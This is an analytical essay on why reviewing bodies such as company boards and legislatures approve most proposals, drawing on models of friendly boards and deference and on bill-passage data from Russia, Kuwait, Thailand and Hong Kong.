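In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (working paper 2005, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007), Adams and Ferreira argue that friendliness towards the proposer, which has so far looked like a weakness, can make a board better informed. Their board advises the chief executive and also monitors him, which here means that it sometimes makes a decision in his place. He likes the advice but values being in control. The directors have time to investigate only one set of possible projects, and often only he knows which set matters,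 so their advice is worthless if he doesn't tell them.

The shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then decides whether to share what he knows. The directors investigate and try to impose the project they prefer, and a more independent board tries harder. If they fail, he keeps control and they advise him. Sharing information gets him better advice, but it also gives the board more reason to intervene. If he values control highly enough, he stops sharing information once the board's independence passes a certain limit.

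The best board for shareholders depends on how much the chief executive values control. If he values it only a little, he will share information even with a fully independent board, so a friendlier one gains them nothing. If he values it more, they may do best with a board just friendly enough to keep him sharing. If he values it a great deal, getting him to share would require such a weak board that they may prefer a fully independent one that he tells nothing. This last case does not arise if the board almost always depends on him for information.

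The argument supports making a board friendlier only down to the limit, where the chief executive already tells it everything. Going further brings in no new information and only makes the board less likely to intervene. Adams and Ferreira's shareholders would therefore stop at the limit, but a chief executive who values control and picks his own board would not. Adams and Ferreira concede that shareholders may have little real control over who joins a board, but think pressure from large investors and the threat of takeover may push boards towards what shareholders would choose.

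The harm from friendliness also depends on how often friendly reviewers act on what they learn. Suppose an independent panel sees only a summary, notices 20% of bad proposals, and refuses all of those. A friendly panel sees the whole file and notices 80%, but refuses only half of those. The friendly panel then stops 40% of bad proposals, twice as many as the independent panel. It would be the worse safeguard if it refused fewer than a quarter of the bad proposals it noticed.

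An independent panel with a guaranteed right to the whole file would stop 80%. The case for friendly reviewers therefore depends on the proposer's power to withhold information. Where a rule can remove that power, enforcing the rule is the better remedy. Adams and Ferreira similarly argue that, in company reform, more independence may harm shareholders by itself but may benefit them if it comes with better disclosure. Rules cannot force out everything, because a chief executive can hand over every document without mentioning which one to worry about.

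Friendliness can also mean that the directors share the chief executive's preferences about projects. Adams and Ferreira find that such directors give better advice, because they have less reason to distort it to influence his choice. But they also intervene less often, and when they do, they choose a project further from what the shareholders want.

Adams and Ferreira's other solution is to split the two jobs, as companies in Germany and some other countries do. The chief executive can speak freely to an advisory board that has no power over him, while a fully independent supervisory board monitors him. If he values control, he will tell the supervisors as little as he can. Critics of the German system complain about this lack of information, but Adams and Ferreira think the split can be worthwhile despite it.

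Another argument for weak boards concerns the chief executive's effort rather than information. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Almazan and Suarez in which a strong board can threaten to dismiss the chief executive and so bargain down his pay after he has done demanding work. He expects this, so he does less of the work. A weak board can't make the threat, which gives him more reason to make the effort. The argument again depends on the board being unable to promise in advance that it will treat him fairly.

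### When a reviewer should trust the proposer

A reviewer who has good information, no fear and no bias towards the proposer may still be right to approve a proposal that fails her own check. Suppose a proposer considers 100 safe ideas and 100 unsafe ones. It submits only the ideas that pass its vetting, which is 90% accurate, so the reviewer receives 90 safe ideas and 10 unsafe ones. Her own check is 60% accurate, and its errors are unrelated to the proposer's.

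Her check marks 36 of the safe proposals and six of the unsafe ones as unsafe, so 36 of the 42 proposals marked unsafe (86%) are actually safe. If wrongly refusing a safe proposal is as bad as wrongly approving an unsafe one, she should approve every proposal, including those marked unsafe, and the check is of no use to her.

Now suppose the proposer submits every idea regardless of its vetting. The reviewer's check flags 40 safe proposals and 60 unsafe ones as unsafe. A proposal that fails it therefore has only a 40% chance of being safe, and she should refuse it. Her check and its result are the same as in the first case, but she can no longer infer from the proposer's decision to submit that the proposal passed a much better test than hers.

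| What the proposer submits | Safe submissions | Unsafe submissions | Chance of safety when the reviewer's check says "unsafe" | Better decision if both errors are equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ideas that pass its vetting | 90 | 10 | 86% | Approve |
| Those, plus half of the ideas that fail | 95 | 55 | 54% | Approve |
| Everything | 100 | 100 | 40% | Refuse |

In the middle row, the proposer begins to submit half of its failed ideas, and the number of unsafe proposals the deferring reviewer approves rises from 10 to 55. If the two errors are equally bad, she should still approve even if she knows about the change. She should begin to refuse only when the proposer submits more than 60% of its failed ideas.

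Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. If the proposer submits only vetted ideas and five members each run an independent check that is 60% accurate, a proposal that fails all five checks would still have a 54% chance of being safe.

The stakes matter much more. The reviewer in the first case would refuse six safe proposals for every unsafe one if she followed her check. She should still follow the check, despite the proposer's better vetting, if approving an unsafe proposal is more than six times as bad as refusing a safe one. If it is more than 13.5 times as bad, she should refuse even the proposals that pass. Even with the same proposer and the same evidence, deference may therefore be reasonable for small, reversible decisions but reckless for dangerous ones.

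Deference also weakens the proposer's incentive to vet its proposals, because a reviewer who approves everything will approve unvetted proposals too. The proposer will keep vetting only if it has some other reason to, such as having to pay for any harm itself or facing an audit afterwards. The reviewer in the cherry-picking model of Ali, Mihm and Siga faces a similar problem.

The proposer may also choose projects that look good over ones that are better. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows more about several projects than the decision-maker who must choose one. The two want the same things, except that the adviser doesn't take into account how much the decision-maker values her alternative to all the projects. When that alternative is moderately attractive, the adviser leans towards recommending projects that look better to the decision-maker,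 even when both would be better off with a different one. A submission is then partly evidence that the proposer expects the project to look good.

Reviewers sometimes have a reason to approve a proposal they expect to fail. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Dominguez-Martinez and others in which a board learns how able a new chief executive is by watching how his projects turn out. The board may let him pursue a project with an expected loss because the result will help it decide whether to keep him. Such a board approves many of his early projects without trusting or agreeing with him.

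### Telling selection, fear and deference apart

Panels of hand-picked, frightened or trusting members can all approve nearly 100% of proposals, but their patterns of dissent should differ. On the panel whose members each independently object to 10% of proposals, 33% of proposals draw exactly one objection, although the panel refuses only 0.9%. Frightened members should avoid lone objections above all, because a lone objection fails and brings punishment. Members who defer out of trust also have little reason to object. Frequent lone dissent therefore points to selection rather than fear or deference.

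Unanimity is harder to interpret, but in a large body it can rule out some explanations. In an assembly of 248 people, if each member independently voted against 1% of bills, about 8% of bills would receive no votes against. Thailand's appointed assembly passed 77% of its bills without a vote against. Either hardly anyone had a reason to object to most of those bills, or the members were not voting independently. Either fear or the custom of a united front that Wallop described would produce this pattern.

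More direct evidence would come from asking members privately what they think, or from changing one feature of the panel at a time.

| Observation | If members agree with the proposer | If members are afraid | If members defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members give their views anonymously | Their views match their votes | Their views are more critical than their votes | They favour approval, but many had doubts after their own checks |
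| A new rule stops the proposer from dismissing members | Little change | Dissent rises | Little change |
| An outsider picks new members, whom the proposer can still dismiss | Refusals probably rise | Little change | Little change if the new members trust the proposer as much |
| Members learn that the proposer has stopped vetting | Little change | Dissent may rise if everyone hears the news | Refusals rise |

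Each of these tests can mislead. A rule against dismissal will not make members independent if they hope the proposer will give them another job. An anonymous survey of five people may not feel anonymous to them. The causes can also overlap, because a proposer can pick people who are trusting by nature or who badly need the fee.

Comparing friendly panels with independent ones is even less reliable. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, chief executives get friendlier boards because they have performed well, so companies with friendly boards could have better results even if friendliness did harm. Adams and colleagues make this warning a main theme of their survey. A change imposed from outside, such as a new law on members' terms, is more informative because the proposer's record did not cause it.

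An auditor could also submit a test proposal with a serious flaw that a careful reader would find. Members who defer would probably approve it without noticing the flaw. Frightened members might notice the flaw, mention it in their private notes and approve the proposal anyway. Members who share the proposer's aims would have no reason to hide what they found and would probably reject the proposal if the flaw threatened those aims.

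## Government bills across countries: how often they pass and how much they change

Legislatures vote in public and keep their records for decades, so there is far more evidence about them than about any company's internal panel. In most democracies voters choose the legislators and the chief executive has little say, which makes legislatures a useful comparison for bodies whose members the proposer picks.

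### Box scores in 39 countries

Saiegh's average box score of 74.2% comes from 623 country-years, each covering the bills that one country's chief executive introduced in one year. At the low end, the lower house approved 9.8% of the executive's bills in Brazil in 1954–55, 10.7% in Ecuador in 1986 and 11.6% in Costa Rica in 1989. Eleven country-years scored 100%: Canada in 1955, Ireland in 1991, and Bangladesh in every year from 1991 to 1999. Saiegh classes all three countries as Westminster-style systems (parliamentary governments on the British model).

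He puts the true average between 72.3% and 76.1% with 99% confidence. That range is probably too narrow, because years from the same country tend to be similar and so add less information than the same number of separate countries would. For some countries he had only one figure for a whole legislative term and had to spread it across the years of that term. The sample also mixes types of regime, including, for example, Brazil from 1968 to 1981, when the military ruled.

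According to Saiegh, none of the patterns he reports depend on whether the United States is included. He cites a count of 233 significant American bills from 1977 to 1996, in which presidents got most of what they wanted about 69% of the time.

### A benchmark based on coin flips

A rate of 74% is hard to judge without a baseline. Saiegh adapted one that Hammond and Fraser had devised for the American Congress, which estimates how often a chief executive would win if legislators voted at random. If every legislator flipped a coin, the executive would win about half the time.

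A slightly more realistic version includes parties. Suppose a legislature has three members, A, B and C, who each vote by flipping a coin. Only A belongs to the chief executive's party, and the chief executive always wants what A wants. A loses only when B and C both vote the other way, which happens in two of the eight equally likely results, so the chief executive wins 75% of the time. The figure is the same for bills the chief executive favours, which fail only if B and C both vote no.

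For larger parties, Saiegh simulated 5,000 votes in a legislature of 100 members who each voted by coin flip, with the chief executive taking the side that most of her party's members landed on. The larger her party, the more often its majority agrees with the majority of the whole chamber. The table compares some of his simulated results with the actual averages for governments whose party held a similar share of seats.

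| Seats held by the chief executive's party, out of 100 | Success expected from coin flips | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 51% |
| 25 | 67% | 69% |
| 45 | 74% | 75% |
| 60 | 80% | 85% |
| 75 | 82% | 88% |

The two columns are close, especially in the middle. Saiegh takes this as support for his view that chief executives lose votes because legislators are hard to predict. If chief executives could predict the votes perfectly, their success would not depend on how many seats their party held.

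However, the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Governments passed about 96% of their bills on average in his British data and about 42% in his Ecuadorean data. Those two figures average 69%, which is near the benchmark, even though neither country's legislators behaved as if they were flipping coins. Saiegh warns that averages hide this variation. Presidents Rodrigo Borja of Ecuador and Juscelino Kubitschek of Brazil each had years in which they passed less than 30% of their bills. With a similar share of the seats, Jean-Luc Dehaene in Belgium and Konrad Adenauer in West Germany passed more than two-thirds of theirs.

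Differences between countries mattered much more than the share of seats held by the chief executive's party. Within a country, holding about 11 more seats in 100 than usual raised the predicted share of bills passed by only about 3%, though the effect was larger in some countries, including Ecuador, where it was 16%. Saiegh therefore ranks chief executives against what he would expect in their own country, given the size of their party. The best performer in the British sample was Harold Wilson, who passed 98.5% of his bills in 1965, barely above the British average. The best in Ecuador was León Febres Cordero, who passed 64.7% in 1985 with a party that held about 13% of the seats.

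By this standard, a Westminster-style prime minister has to pass almost all government bills to count as successful, while a president facing a highly fragmented legislature does very well to pass more than two-thirds. An approval rate of 96% is ordinary in the House of Commons but would have been extraordinary in Ecuador's congress. A review panel's approval rate also has to be compared with the ordinary rate for its kind of panel, which nobody has worked out for most kinds.

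### Why prime ministers rarely lose

Saiegh (2011), *Patterns of Statutory Policy Making Around the World*, expands his earlier data to more than fifty countries from 1946 to 2008, including some with short democratic histories, such as Pakistan. *Policy differences among parliamentary and presidential systems*, also by Saiegh, covers 52 countries and extends the data to 2012. Prime ministers did better than presidents at getting their bills passed, whether or not they had a majority.

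| Type of government | Prime ministers' average box score | Presidents' average box score |
|---|---|---|
| All majority governments | about 83% | 67.5% |
| All minority governments | about 83% | 62.6% |
| Majority coalitions | 76% | 66% |
| Minority coalitions | 84% | 62% |

Prime ministers whose own party held a majority had the highest passage rate, 88%. Surprisingly, those leading minority coalitions did better than those leading majority coalitions. Saiegh argues that coalitions in general do poorly because their members often disagree and can block one another. Minority governments may take more care to find support before submitting a bill because they know they lack the votes, but his figures can't confirm this.

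Party discipline is part of the reason prime ministers so often win votes on their bills, even though they do not appoint the legislators. A small loss of discipline makes a large difference. Suppose the governing party has 55 of 100 seats, the opposition always votes no, and a bill needs 51 votes. The government can then lose up to four of its own members' votes and still pass the bill. If each member independently rebels on 2% of bills, 99.5% of bills pass. At a 5% rebellion rate, 86% pass, and at 10%, only 35% pass. Real rebels talk to one another and object to the same bills, so these exact figures would not hold, but the example shows how two governments with the same majority can have very different records.

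Party discipline was weak in Colombia. Its presidents often had a majority of their own party in congress, but candidates could run under the party's name without its approval, and they competed against others from the same party. In Saiegh's Colombian data, the average box score, or share of the president's bills that congress passed, is 51%.

Another reason government bills pass is the vote of confidence. In a parliamentary system the government must resign if it loses the support of the legislature, and the prime minister can usually call an early election. In some countries the prime minister can also attach a confidence vote to a particular bill. Suppose a member of the governing party has the deciding vote on a bill she dislikes, but she would dislike the fall of the government more, perhaps because she would lose her seat. On an ordinary vote she would stop the bill. If the prime minister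 makes it a matter of confidence, she votes for it, although her opinion of the bill has not changed.

Prime ministers also control promotion. They usually choose their ministers from among the legislators, and most ambitious legislators want a cabinet post. A member who doesn't fear losing her seat may still be reluctant to annoy the person who could make her a minister. Presidents generally have less to offer legislators, because in most presidential systems nobody can be a minister and a legislator at once. Under Saiegh's definition, a president also cannot dissolve the legislature.

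A prime minister has some of the same power over legislators that a chief executive has over a board, even though voters elect the legislators. Unlike the board, legislators can also dismiss the prime minister, which gives the government a reason to be careful about what it submits.

Saiegh looked for signs that prime ministers were more careful than presidents, but found that prime ministers introduced an average of 131 bills a year and presidents 109, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chief executives who introduced fewer bills did not have higher passage rates either. This counts against the idea that governments achieve high passage rates simply by introducing few bills. It is weak evidence on whether they hold back the bills most likely to fail, because nobody has a list of those bills. Saiegh also notes that his data could not show whether prime ministers were more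 careful about what their bills contained. Holmgren and Dahlström's Swedish figures suggest that ministers there did hold some proposals back.

Governments that control the timetable can also delay a vote until they have counted enough supporters, or never hold it. A bill that never gets a vote lowers the box score (the share of government bills that pass) if the government has already introduced it, but it does not appear as a defeat in the record of floor votes.

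High approval rates are therefore common in democracies, and so are complaints about them. *Rethinking 'Rubber Stamps'* (Noble, 2015) notes that people have called the British, French, German and New Zealand parliaments "rubber stamps".

### What happens to bills after submission

If a legislature had no influence, and nobody else used it to change bills, they would leave it unchanged. Ben Noble, a political scientist who studies the Russian parliament, tested whether this is true of authoritarian countries. He began with OECD data on budget bills in 33 countries he classed as non-democracies. He wrote in The Conversation that around three quarters of those that supplied data reported changes to spending figures, both up and down, while the bill was in the legislature.

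The countries supplied this information themselves, and it does not show how much the figures changed or who requested the changes. Official accounts can also be wrong. An OECD report on Russia stated that parliament had never changed the budget's total, but Noble found that the total for 2002 rose by about 76 billion roubles, or 4%, between the government's draft and the final law.

He then collected the texts of Russian bills that the president or government submitted between 2008 and 2013 and that became law. After removing types of bill that were not comparable, he had 837 pairs of drafts and laws. Most bills had changed, some of them enormously. For example, in June 2013 the government submitted a two-page bill about registering aircraft. By October it was 65 pages long and dealt with complicated details of tax law.

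Noble concluded that most of the changes to these Russian bills came from disagreements between ministers and other members of the executive, who kept arguing after the cabinet had approved a bill. The evidence was a statistical analysis of the amendments and case studies of how particular bills developed. The usual reasoning would instead treat the changes as evidence that Russian legislators had more power than people thought.

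This can happen because the government is in a hurry and submits a bill before its ministries have agreed on the details. Sometimes a minister who was left out of the discussion first learns of a bill when it reaches parliament, and uses the remaining stages to fight it. It is safe to reopen the argument in parliament because most legislators will approve whatever the ministers settle on. Noble (2020), in *Authoritarian Amendments*, argues that this helps a divided executive, because ministers can learn what their colleagues are proposing and check whether they are keeping their agreements.

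One bill in his thesis looks like a clear case of rubber-stamping. The Federal Security Service, the successor to the KGB, drafted it to widen the definition of treason. The lower house, the State Duma, passed it at first reading in September 2012 by 449 votes to none. A month later it held the second and third readings three minutes apart. Vladimir Putin signed the bill in November.

But the government had submitted that bill in December 2008. The following month, then-President Dmitry Medvedev's staff stopped it, saying its wording could be interpreted too broadly. It stayed in the Duma for nearly four years and moved again only after Putin had returned to the presidency. Four amendments then changed 37% of the text, by Noble's measure, and made the bill tougher. Some evidence, which he calls inconclusive, suggests that the security service wrote the amendments.

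The president's office resisted this bill. To do so, it didn't need an independent Duma, only a stage in the process at which it could stop a bill. A researcher who saw only the final votes would miss this resistance, and one who saw the long delay and the amendments might attribute it to the legislators.

### Who changes a budget?

Budgets are a good place to look for legislators' influence because researchers can measure changes in roubles and see who benefits. In *Amending budget bills in the Russian State Duma*, Noble compared the draft budgets for 2002 to 2016 with the laws passed. After 2002 the total never changed in parliament, but the division of money between areas such as defence, health and education changed every year.

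These changes fell sharply after the 2002 budget. From the next budget on, the government consulted legislators in "zero readings" before it submitted the bill, so some of the bargaining had probably moved to a stage that can't be seen by comparing drafts with laws. But over the following years, the Duma also spent less than half as much time discussing the budget on the floor, and the number of readings fell from four to three. Legislators may have gained a say before submission while losing power overall. The preference for settling things early seems to have continued. In *Volodin's Duma*, Noble reports that the speaker elected in 2016 wanted to filter initiatives before anyone introduced them.

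The changes seem at first to favour the legislators. On average, from 2011 to 2016, they moved money away from defence, security, administration and the economy and towards housing, education and social policy, which a legislator might want to show voters. Stephen White had found a similar pattern in the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, and tentatively suggested that deputies were passing on the public's wishes.

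Noble is more cautious. Six budgets are too few to establish a trend, especially when they vary so much. To infer who won, one would also need to know what the executive and the deputies each wanted, and there is little information about that. The government might have planned the changes in advance so that loyal deputies could claim credit for them.

Records of who proposed each amendment show the executive's influence more clearly. From 2008 to 2016, the government formally sponsored an average of about 82% of the successful amendments to its own budgets, and nearly all the amendments it proposed succeeded. Legislators also had some successes. Stanislav Govorukhin, a film director who sat for the ruling party, obtained a change concerning the Lenfilm studio, and three Communist deputies increased health spending in the 2014 budget.

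But an amendment's sponsor may not be the person who wanted it. In Sweden, according to research that Noble cites, the government sometimes sponsored changes because parliament had demanded them. French ministers could present legislators' ideas as their own. In both countries, counting sponsors would understate legislators' influence. The evidence for Russia suggests that counting sponsors usually overstates it there, because ministries got legislators to introduce amendments the ministries had written.

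Some amendments involve no conflict. In October 2014, four weeks after the government had submitted its budget, Putin ordered changes to the salaries of officials at the state audit office, so the bill had to be updated with the new figures. Other amendments seem to continue a dispute over money. Ministries added about 337 billion roubles of spending to the 2016 budget after the cabinet had approved it and before it reached the Duma. Noble thinks legislators' influence, routine updating and disputes between ministries each explain some of the changes, but he does not claim to know the exact shares.

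### Failed bills and altered words

The same difficulty affects bills that never become law. A box score counts every failure as a loss for the chief executive, and Saiegh has argued that failure to win approval must count as a defeat. Noble compares this to treating every death as a murder. Bills can also fail because governments change their minds, new ministers drop their predecessors' projects, or another bill does the same job. In Britain, the Banking Bill (No. 2) failed only as part of a special procedure for passing laws quickly, and an identical bill became law.

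In authoritarian legislatures, opponents of the ruler rarely have enough seats to block anything. Noble cites data from 1946 to 2008 showing that the ruling party in such legislatures held less than three quarters of the seats in only 17% of cases. Members of the ruling party can rebel, as some did in Brazil under military rule, but they risk severe punishment.

Noble examined 39 executive bills that failed in Russia from 2008 to 2013, and looked for their ideas in other bills to find out why they had failed. If legislators had stopped a bill because they opposed its provisions, they should not have passed the same provisions in another law soon afterward. If they did, the executive probably had its own reasons for dropping the first bill. Noble grouped his case studies under ideas that had moved to other bills, the influence of committees, and changes of mind within the executive.

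His objection matters for Saiegh's figures. If the average box score is about 74%, legislators rejected at most about 26% of bills. They may have rejected far fewer, since a withdrawn bill lowers the score as much as a rejected one.

Comparing texts avoids some of these problems because it can detect changes that no vote records. It is good evidence against the claim that bills pass through authoritarian legislatures untouched, but much poorer evidence about whether the changes were important. For example, one of Noble's measures compares how often each word occurs in the draft and in the law. It would find no change if "the ministry must inform the court" became "the court must inform the ministry", even though the duty had moved from one body to the other.

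The treason bill shows how much can depend on a single word. Russian law had defined treason as certain acts that harmed the country's "external security". The bill deleted "external", and a lawyer who had worked on treason cases warned that the charge could now cover almost anything. The aircraft bill, by contrast, changed almost completely when measured by its text, but much of the new material was about tax and had little to do with the original proposal. Such a large change does not necessarily mean that anyone had objected to the rules for registering aircraft.

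The 837 bills Noble studied all became law, so they also provide no evidence of how many other bills failed or why. Like an approval rate, the comparison excludes any changes the proposer made before submission.

### An elected assembly under an unelected ruler

Noble's explanation competes with an older one in which authoritarian rulers use legislatures to win over possible opponents, a strategy known as co-optation. Gandhi and Przeworski argued that a ruler can offer such people either money and privileges or changes in policy. On this account, bills change and legislators cooperate because the legislators have something to bargain with. This account is difficult to test because neither side usually announces what it gave or received.

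Kuwait provides unusually good evidence. Its Emir inherits his position and chooses the government, but new laws need the approval of the National Assembly, which has fifty elected members. Up to sixteen ministers also vote in the assembly. If all sixteen vote together, the government needs the votes of little more than a third of the elected members for a simple majority.

Tavana and York (2020), in *Cooptation in Practice*, collected the votes on 3,337 of the 3,595 laws that the assembly passed between 1963 and 2016. They used the ministers' votes to identify the government's position, which they take to be the Emir's because he can dismiss a minister at any time. Ministers opposed one another on only five of these final votes, all in 1963.

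The elected members mostly agreed with the government. Noes and abstentions made up about 7% of all votes cast, about 9% among elected members and about 2% among ministers. Members missed nearly a third of the votes. Tavana and York interpret this as neglect of duty rather than protest, because members who were often absent also did less to challenge ministers in other ways. Ministers were absent even more often, but more of them attended when a vote was close.

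Tavana and York could not observe payments to legislators, so they used oil revenue to test whether money bought cooperation. Oil provided about 91% of the Kuwaiti government's income between 1993 and 2015, and its price depends largely on events outside Kuwait. They report that a standard increase in oil revenue raised the rate at which elected members voted with the ministers by 1.5 percentage points. Giving a ministry to someone from an ideological group, such as the Islamists or the liberals, had about the same effect on that group's members.

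These effects are small and have other possible explanations. When oil revenue is high, the government can propose more generous laws, and members may vote for them because they like them, without anyone receiving a private payment. Similarly, a government may bring a group into the cabinet because the two have already moved closer together. The findings are consistent with governments buying legislators' support, and there had been a scandal in 2011 over millions of dollars paid into the bank accounts of two members. But the statistical result doesn't show whether members cooperated because they were bribed or because they liked what the government proposed.

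The records also omit bills that failed, because Kuwait does not number its bills and researchers cannot track them. Tavana and York say that bills rarely fail in final votes anyway, since the government usually avoids embarrassment by keeping a bill that would lose off the floor. The 9% figure therefore probably understates how often elected members disagreed with the government.

Even so, elected members voted no or abstained about five times as often as ministers on the same body of laws. Part of the gap arises because ministers belong to the government whose position they are supporting. The two groups also face different risks. A minister who votes against the Emir can lose his post the same day. The Emir cannot dismiss a single elected member for a vote, but he can dissolve the whole assembly, and only two of the assemblies elected since 1992 had completed their four-year terms when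 Tavana and York wrote. A lone dissenter in Kuwait therefore has less to fear than the lone director in Warther's model, because the Emir would have to punish all fifty members to punish one.

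## Assemblies whose members the ruler appoints or vets

Some rulers, unlike the Emir of Kuwait, choose most of an assembly's members or decide who may stand for election to it. These assemblies approve nearly every proposal, but so does the British House of Commons, so their amendments, abstentions and speed are more informative than their approval rates. Hong Kong's legislature can also be compared before and after control over its members tightened.

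### Thailand's appointed assembly

General Prayuth Chan-ocha overthrew Thailand's elected government in May 2014 and picked every member of the National Legislative Assembly. According to VOA, more than 100 of the first 220 members were serving or former soldiers, and many members had little or no lawmaking experience. They usually met only twice a week but passed 61 laws in five months, partly because protests had crippled the previous government in its last months and left a backlog.

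The assembly did reject some bills. The Nation's *NLA satisfied with its one-year performance* (2015) reported that members had considered 143 bills in the first year. At first reading, 132 had passed and seven had failed, while the rest were still waiting, so about 95% of the bills decided had passed. The assembly's president said members had rejected many of the junta's proposals. With only seven failed bills, he was either exaggerating or counting proposals that never became bills.

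By February 2019 the assembly had passed 412 laws, according to iLaw figures reported in Prachatai English's *NCPO's legislature rushes 66 bills into law before election* (2019). It passed 66 of them between 18 January and 8 February, just before the election that would replace it. Members had added a third weekly sitting but still passed about seven laws per sitting. They can't have debated most of them for long on the floor, though committees may have examined them earlier.

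Of the 292 bills in iLaw's earlier count, about 225 drew no votes against at third reading. At least one bill supports Wallop Tangkananuwat's defence that members had settled their disputes by then. Bangkok Post's *NLA passes anti-corruption bill* reported that it passed by 197 votes to 1, with seven abstentions. The week before, the panel vetting the bill had removed a clause that would have let the anti-corruption commission use wiretaps, a change that the vote count doesn't show.

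The assembly's changes may have reflected the junta's wishes rather than its members' own. Its vice-president, Peerasak Porchit, said in VOA's report, "Most laws we have amended are because the NCPO [the junta] suggested it." He may have meant revisions to existing laws, not changes to new bills, but either way he attributed most of the changes to the junta. As with the Russian bills that Noble studied, an amendment is poor evidence of a legislator's influence if it is unclear who asked for it.

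Wallop also told Khaosod English that the government had never telephoned the assembly to tell it how to vote. Even if that is true, the junta may not have needed to call, because it had chosen every member, mostly from the armed forces and the civil service. Nipit Intarasombat, who had been elected to parliament eight times, said that opposition votes would be abnormal in such a system and that the assembly was a waste of money.

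Members with doubts seem to have preferred abstaining to voting no. Besides the two votes described at the start, the table includes those on the anti-corruption bill and two election bills, reported in Khaosod English's *NLA Approves Election Laws For Senate and House* (2018).

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crime, December 2016 | 168 | 0 | 4 |
| Selection of senators, earlier vote | 196 | 7 | 7 |
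| Selection of senators, March 2018 | 202 | 1 | 13 |
| Election of the lower house, March 2018 | 211 | 0 | 7 |
| Anti-corruption | 197 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 974 | 9 | 38 |

Abstentions outnumbered noes by about four to one. Together they made up 4.6% of members' votes, compared with about 9% for elected members in Kuwait and 2% for Kuwaiti ministers. Newspapers reported these five votes because the bills were important or contentious, so the share across all the assembly's bills was probably lower.

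### Hong Kong's change of members

Voters used to directly elect half of the 70 members of Hong Kong's Legislative Council, and functional constituencies, which represent trades and professions, chose the rest. South China Morning Post's *How did Hong Kong's first 'patriots-only' Legislative Council perform?* (2025) describes how Beijing changed this in 2021. The council now has 90 seats, of which voters directly elect only 20. Functional constituencies fill 30, and a 1,500-member Election Committee dominated by "patriots" fills the other 40. Even candidates for the directly elected seats need at least ten nominations from that committee, spread across its five sectors.

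Hong Kong Free Press reported that the first election under these rules produced 89 supporters of the establishment and one self-declared centrist. Turnout was 30.2%, down from 58.3% in 2016.

The chief executive, who heads Hong Kong's government, has an advantage because the body that chose him also fills 40 seats and vets candidates for 20 more. Unlike Prayuth in Thailand, he does not appoint these members himself.

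### Counting Hong Kong's bills

Hong Kong's Legislative Council passed 124 of the 128 bills the government submitted in the 2016 to 2021 term, or 96.9%, according to Hong Kong Free Press. In the next term, from 2022 to 2025, the council passed 130 bills and refused one, according to the *Legislative Council Annual Report 2025*, so it passed 99.2% of the bills it decided.

Even this small rise is partly due to a change in which bills are counted. The 128 bills are every bill the government submitted, including any that ran out of time, while the later figure covers only bills the council passed or refused and includes members' own bills. In 2025 alone, the council passed 41 government bills and refused one, a pass rate of 97.6%.

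Published figures for the growth in output differ much more. The council's president, Andrew Leung, reported a rise of over 60%, while the South China Morning Post reported nearly 26%. Both are right, but they cover different periods. The earlier term lasted five years because the government postponed an election, citing Covid-19. Leung compared the 130 bills with the 81 that the council had passed in the corresponding four years. The newspaper compared yearly averages and included the fifth year, when the council passed 46 government bills and two from members. That brings the earlier term's total to 129 bills, or about 26 a year, against about 32 a year in the later term.

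Some reports give 39 bills for that fifth year instead of 46. The difference is the seven bills that were about to pass when South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong's Legislative Council delivers best-ever performance* counted 39. For the later term, China Daily (2024) reported 83 bills in the three years to December 2024. Adding the 43 passed in 2025 gives 126, four short of the official total. This gap is unexplained, but it would not change any of the comparisons here.

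| Period | Who sat in the council | Bills passed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four years of the 2016 term | Members elected under the old rules, with an opposition | 81 | 20 |
| Final session, 2020–21 | Members elected under the old rules, nearly all the opposition gone | 48 | 48 |
| 2022–2025 | Members elected under the new rules | 130 | 32.5 |

The final session of the earlier term lasted three months longer than usual, which explains some of its output but far from all of it.

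### Faster bills and fewer recorded votes

The opposition had rarely been able to defeat a government bill, but it could delay one. Its members demanded quorum counts, spoke for as long as the rules allowed and submitted many amendments. The best-known example was a copyright bill that opponents thought would restrict satire and other uses of protected works online. Without winning a vote on its content, Democrats held up its second reading for three months from December 2015, and the government withdrew it in April 2016.

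A bill to add lay members to the Medical Council, the doctors' regulator, also ran out of time in 2016. Leung Ka-lau, a doctor who represented his profession in the legislature, submitted 112,000 amendments. The legislature rejected them all, but its term ended before the bill reached its third reading.

The government brought back a revised version, which passed in six hours in March 2018. Lawmakers said they accepted it despite its shortcomings because they wanted to avoid further delay. The democrats did not resign until November 2020, so this vote does not show how the legislature acted without an opposition. A different medical bill, which let more foreign-trained doctors practise, is better evidence of that. It passed in less than five hours in October 2021. Pierre Chan, the doctors' representative at the time, compared himself to "a praying mantis trying to stop a chariot" and cast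 the only vote against it.

In the same month, the council passed a controversial film censorship bill after an hour-long meeting at which only five members spoke. Leung said the council could handle twice as many bills because nobody was delaying them. He later said in The Standard's *Quick passage of bills does not mean lawmakers were sloppy* that members still followed every stage of the procedure. That may well be true, but the procedure also takes less time when few members use it to object.

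Recorded votes became rarer too. The South China Morning Post found that 80 of the bills passed in the earlier term (62%) went through third reading on a show of hands, compared with 112 (86%) in the next term. The number passed by roll call, which records how each member voted, fell from 49 to 18. Some of the remaining roll calls were displays of unity. Every member voted for the national security bill in March 2024, including the president, who by convention does not vote.

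A show of hands does not record who dissented, so the fall in roll calls may mean that members disagreed less often or that they left less evidence of disagreement. Members did not all vote alike in the 19 roll calls on government bills from 2022 to 2025, in which the pro-business Liberal Party gave the government the least support of any group.

### What caused the change?

The 2021 election overhaul can't have caused the jump in output, because the jump came before the new rules took effect. In November 2020 four democrats lost their seats after Beijing deemed them unpatriotic, and the remaining 15 resigned in solidarity. The members who then passed 48 bills in a single session had all won their seats under the old rules. The overhaul did make the opposition's return much less likely.

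Dismissals and prosecutions had already removed most of the opposition that the overhaul's selection rules were meant to keep out. Beijing had imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, after mass protests in 2019. By October 2021, most of the city's opposition figures were in prison, on remand or abroad. Most of the democrats who had resigned faced charges of conspiracy to commit subversion over an informal election poll. Critics of Hong Kong's government had reason to fear prison, a heavier penalty than the loss of a seat that directors risk by objecting in Warther's model.

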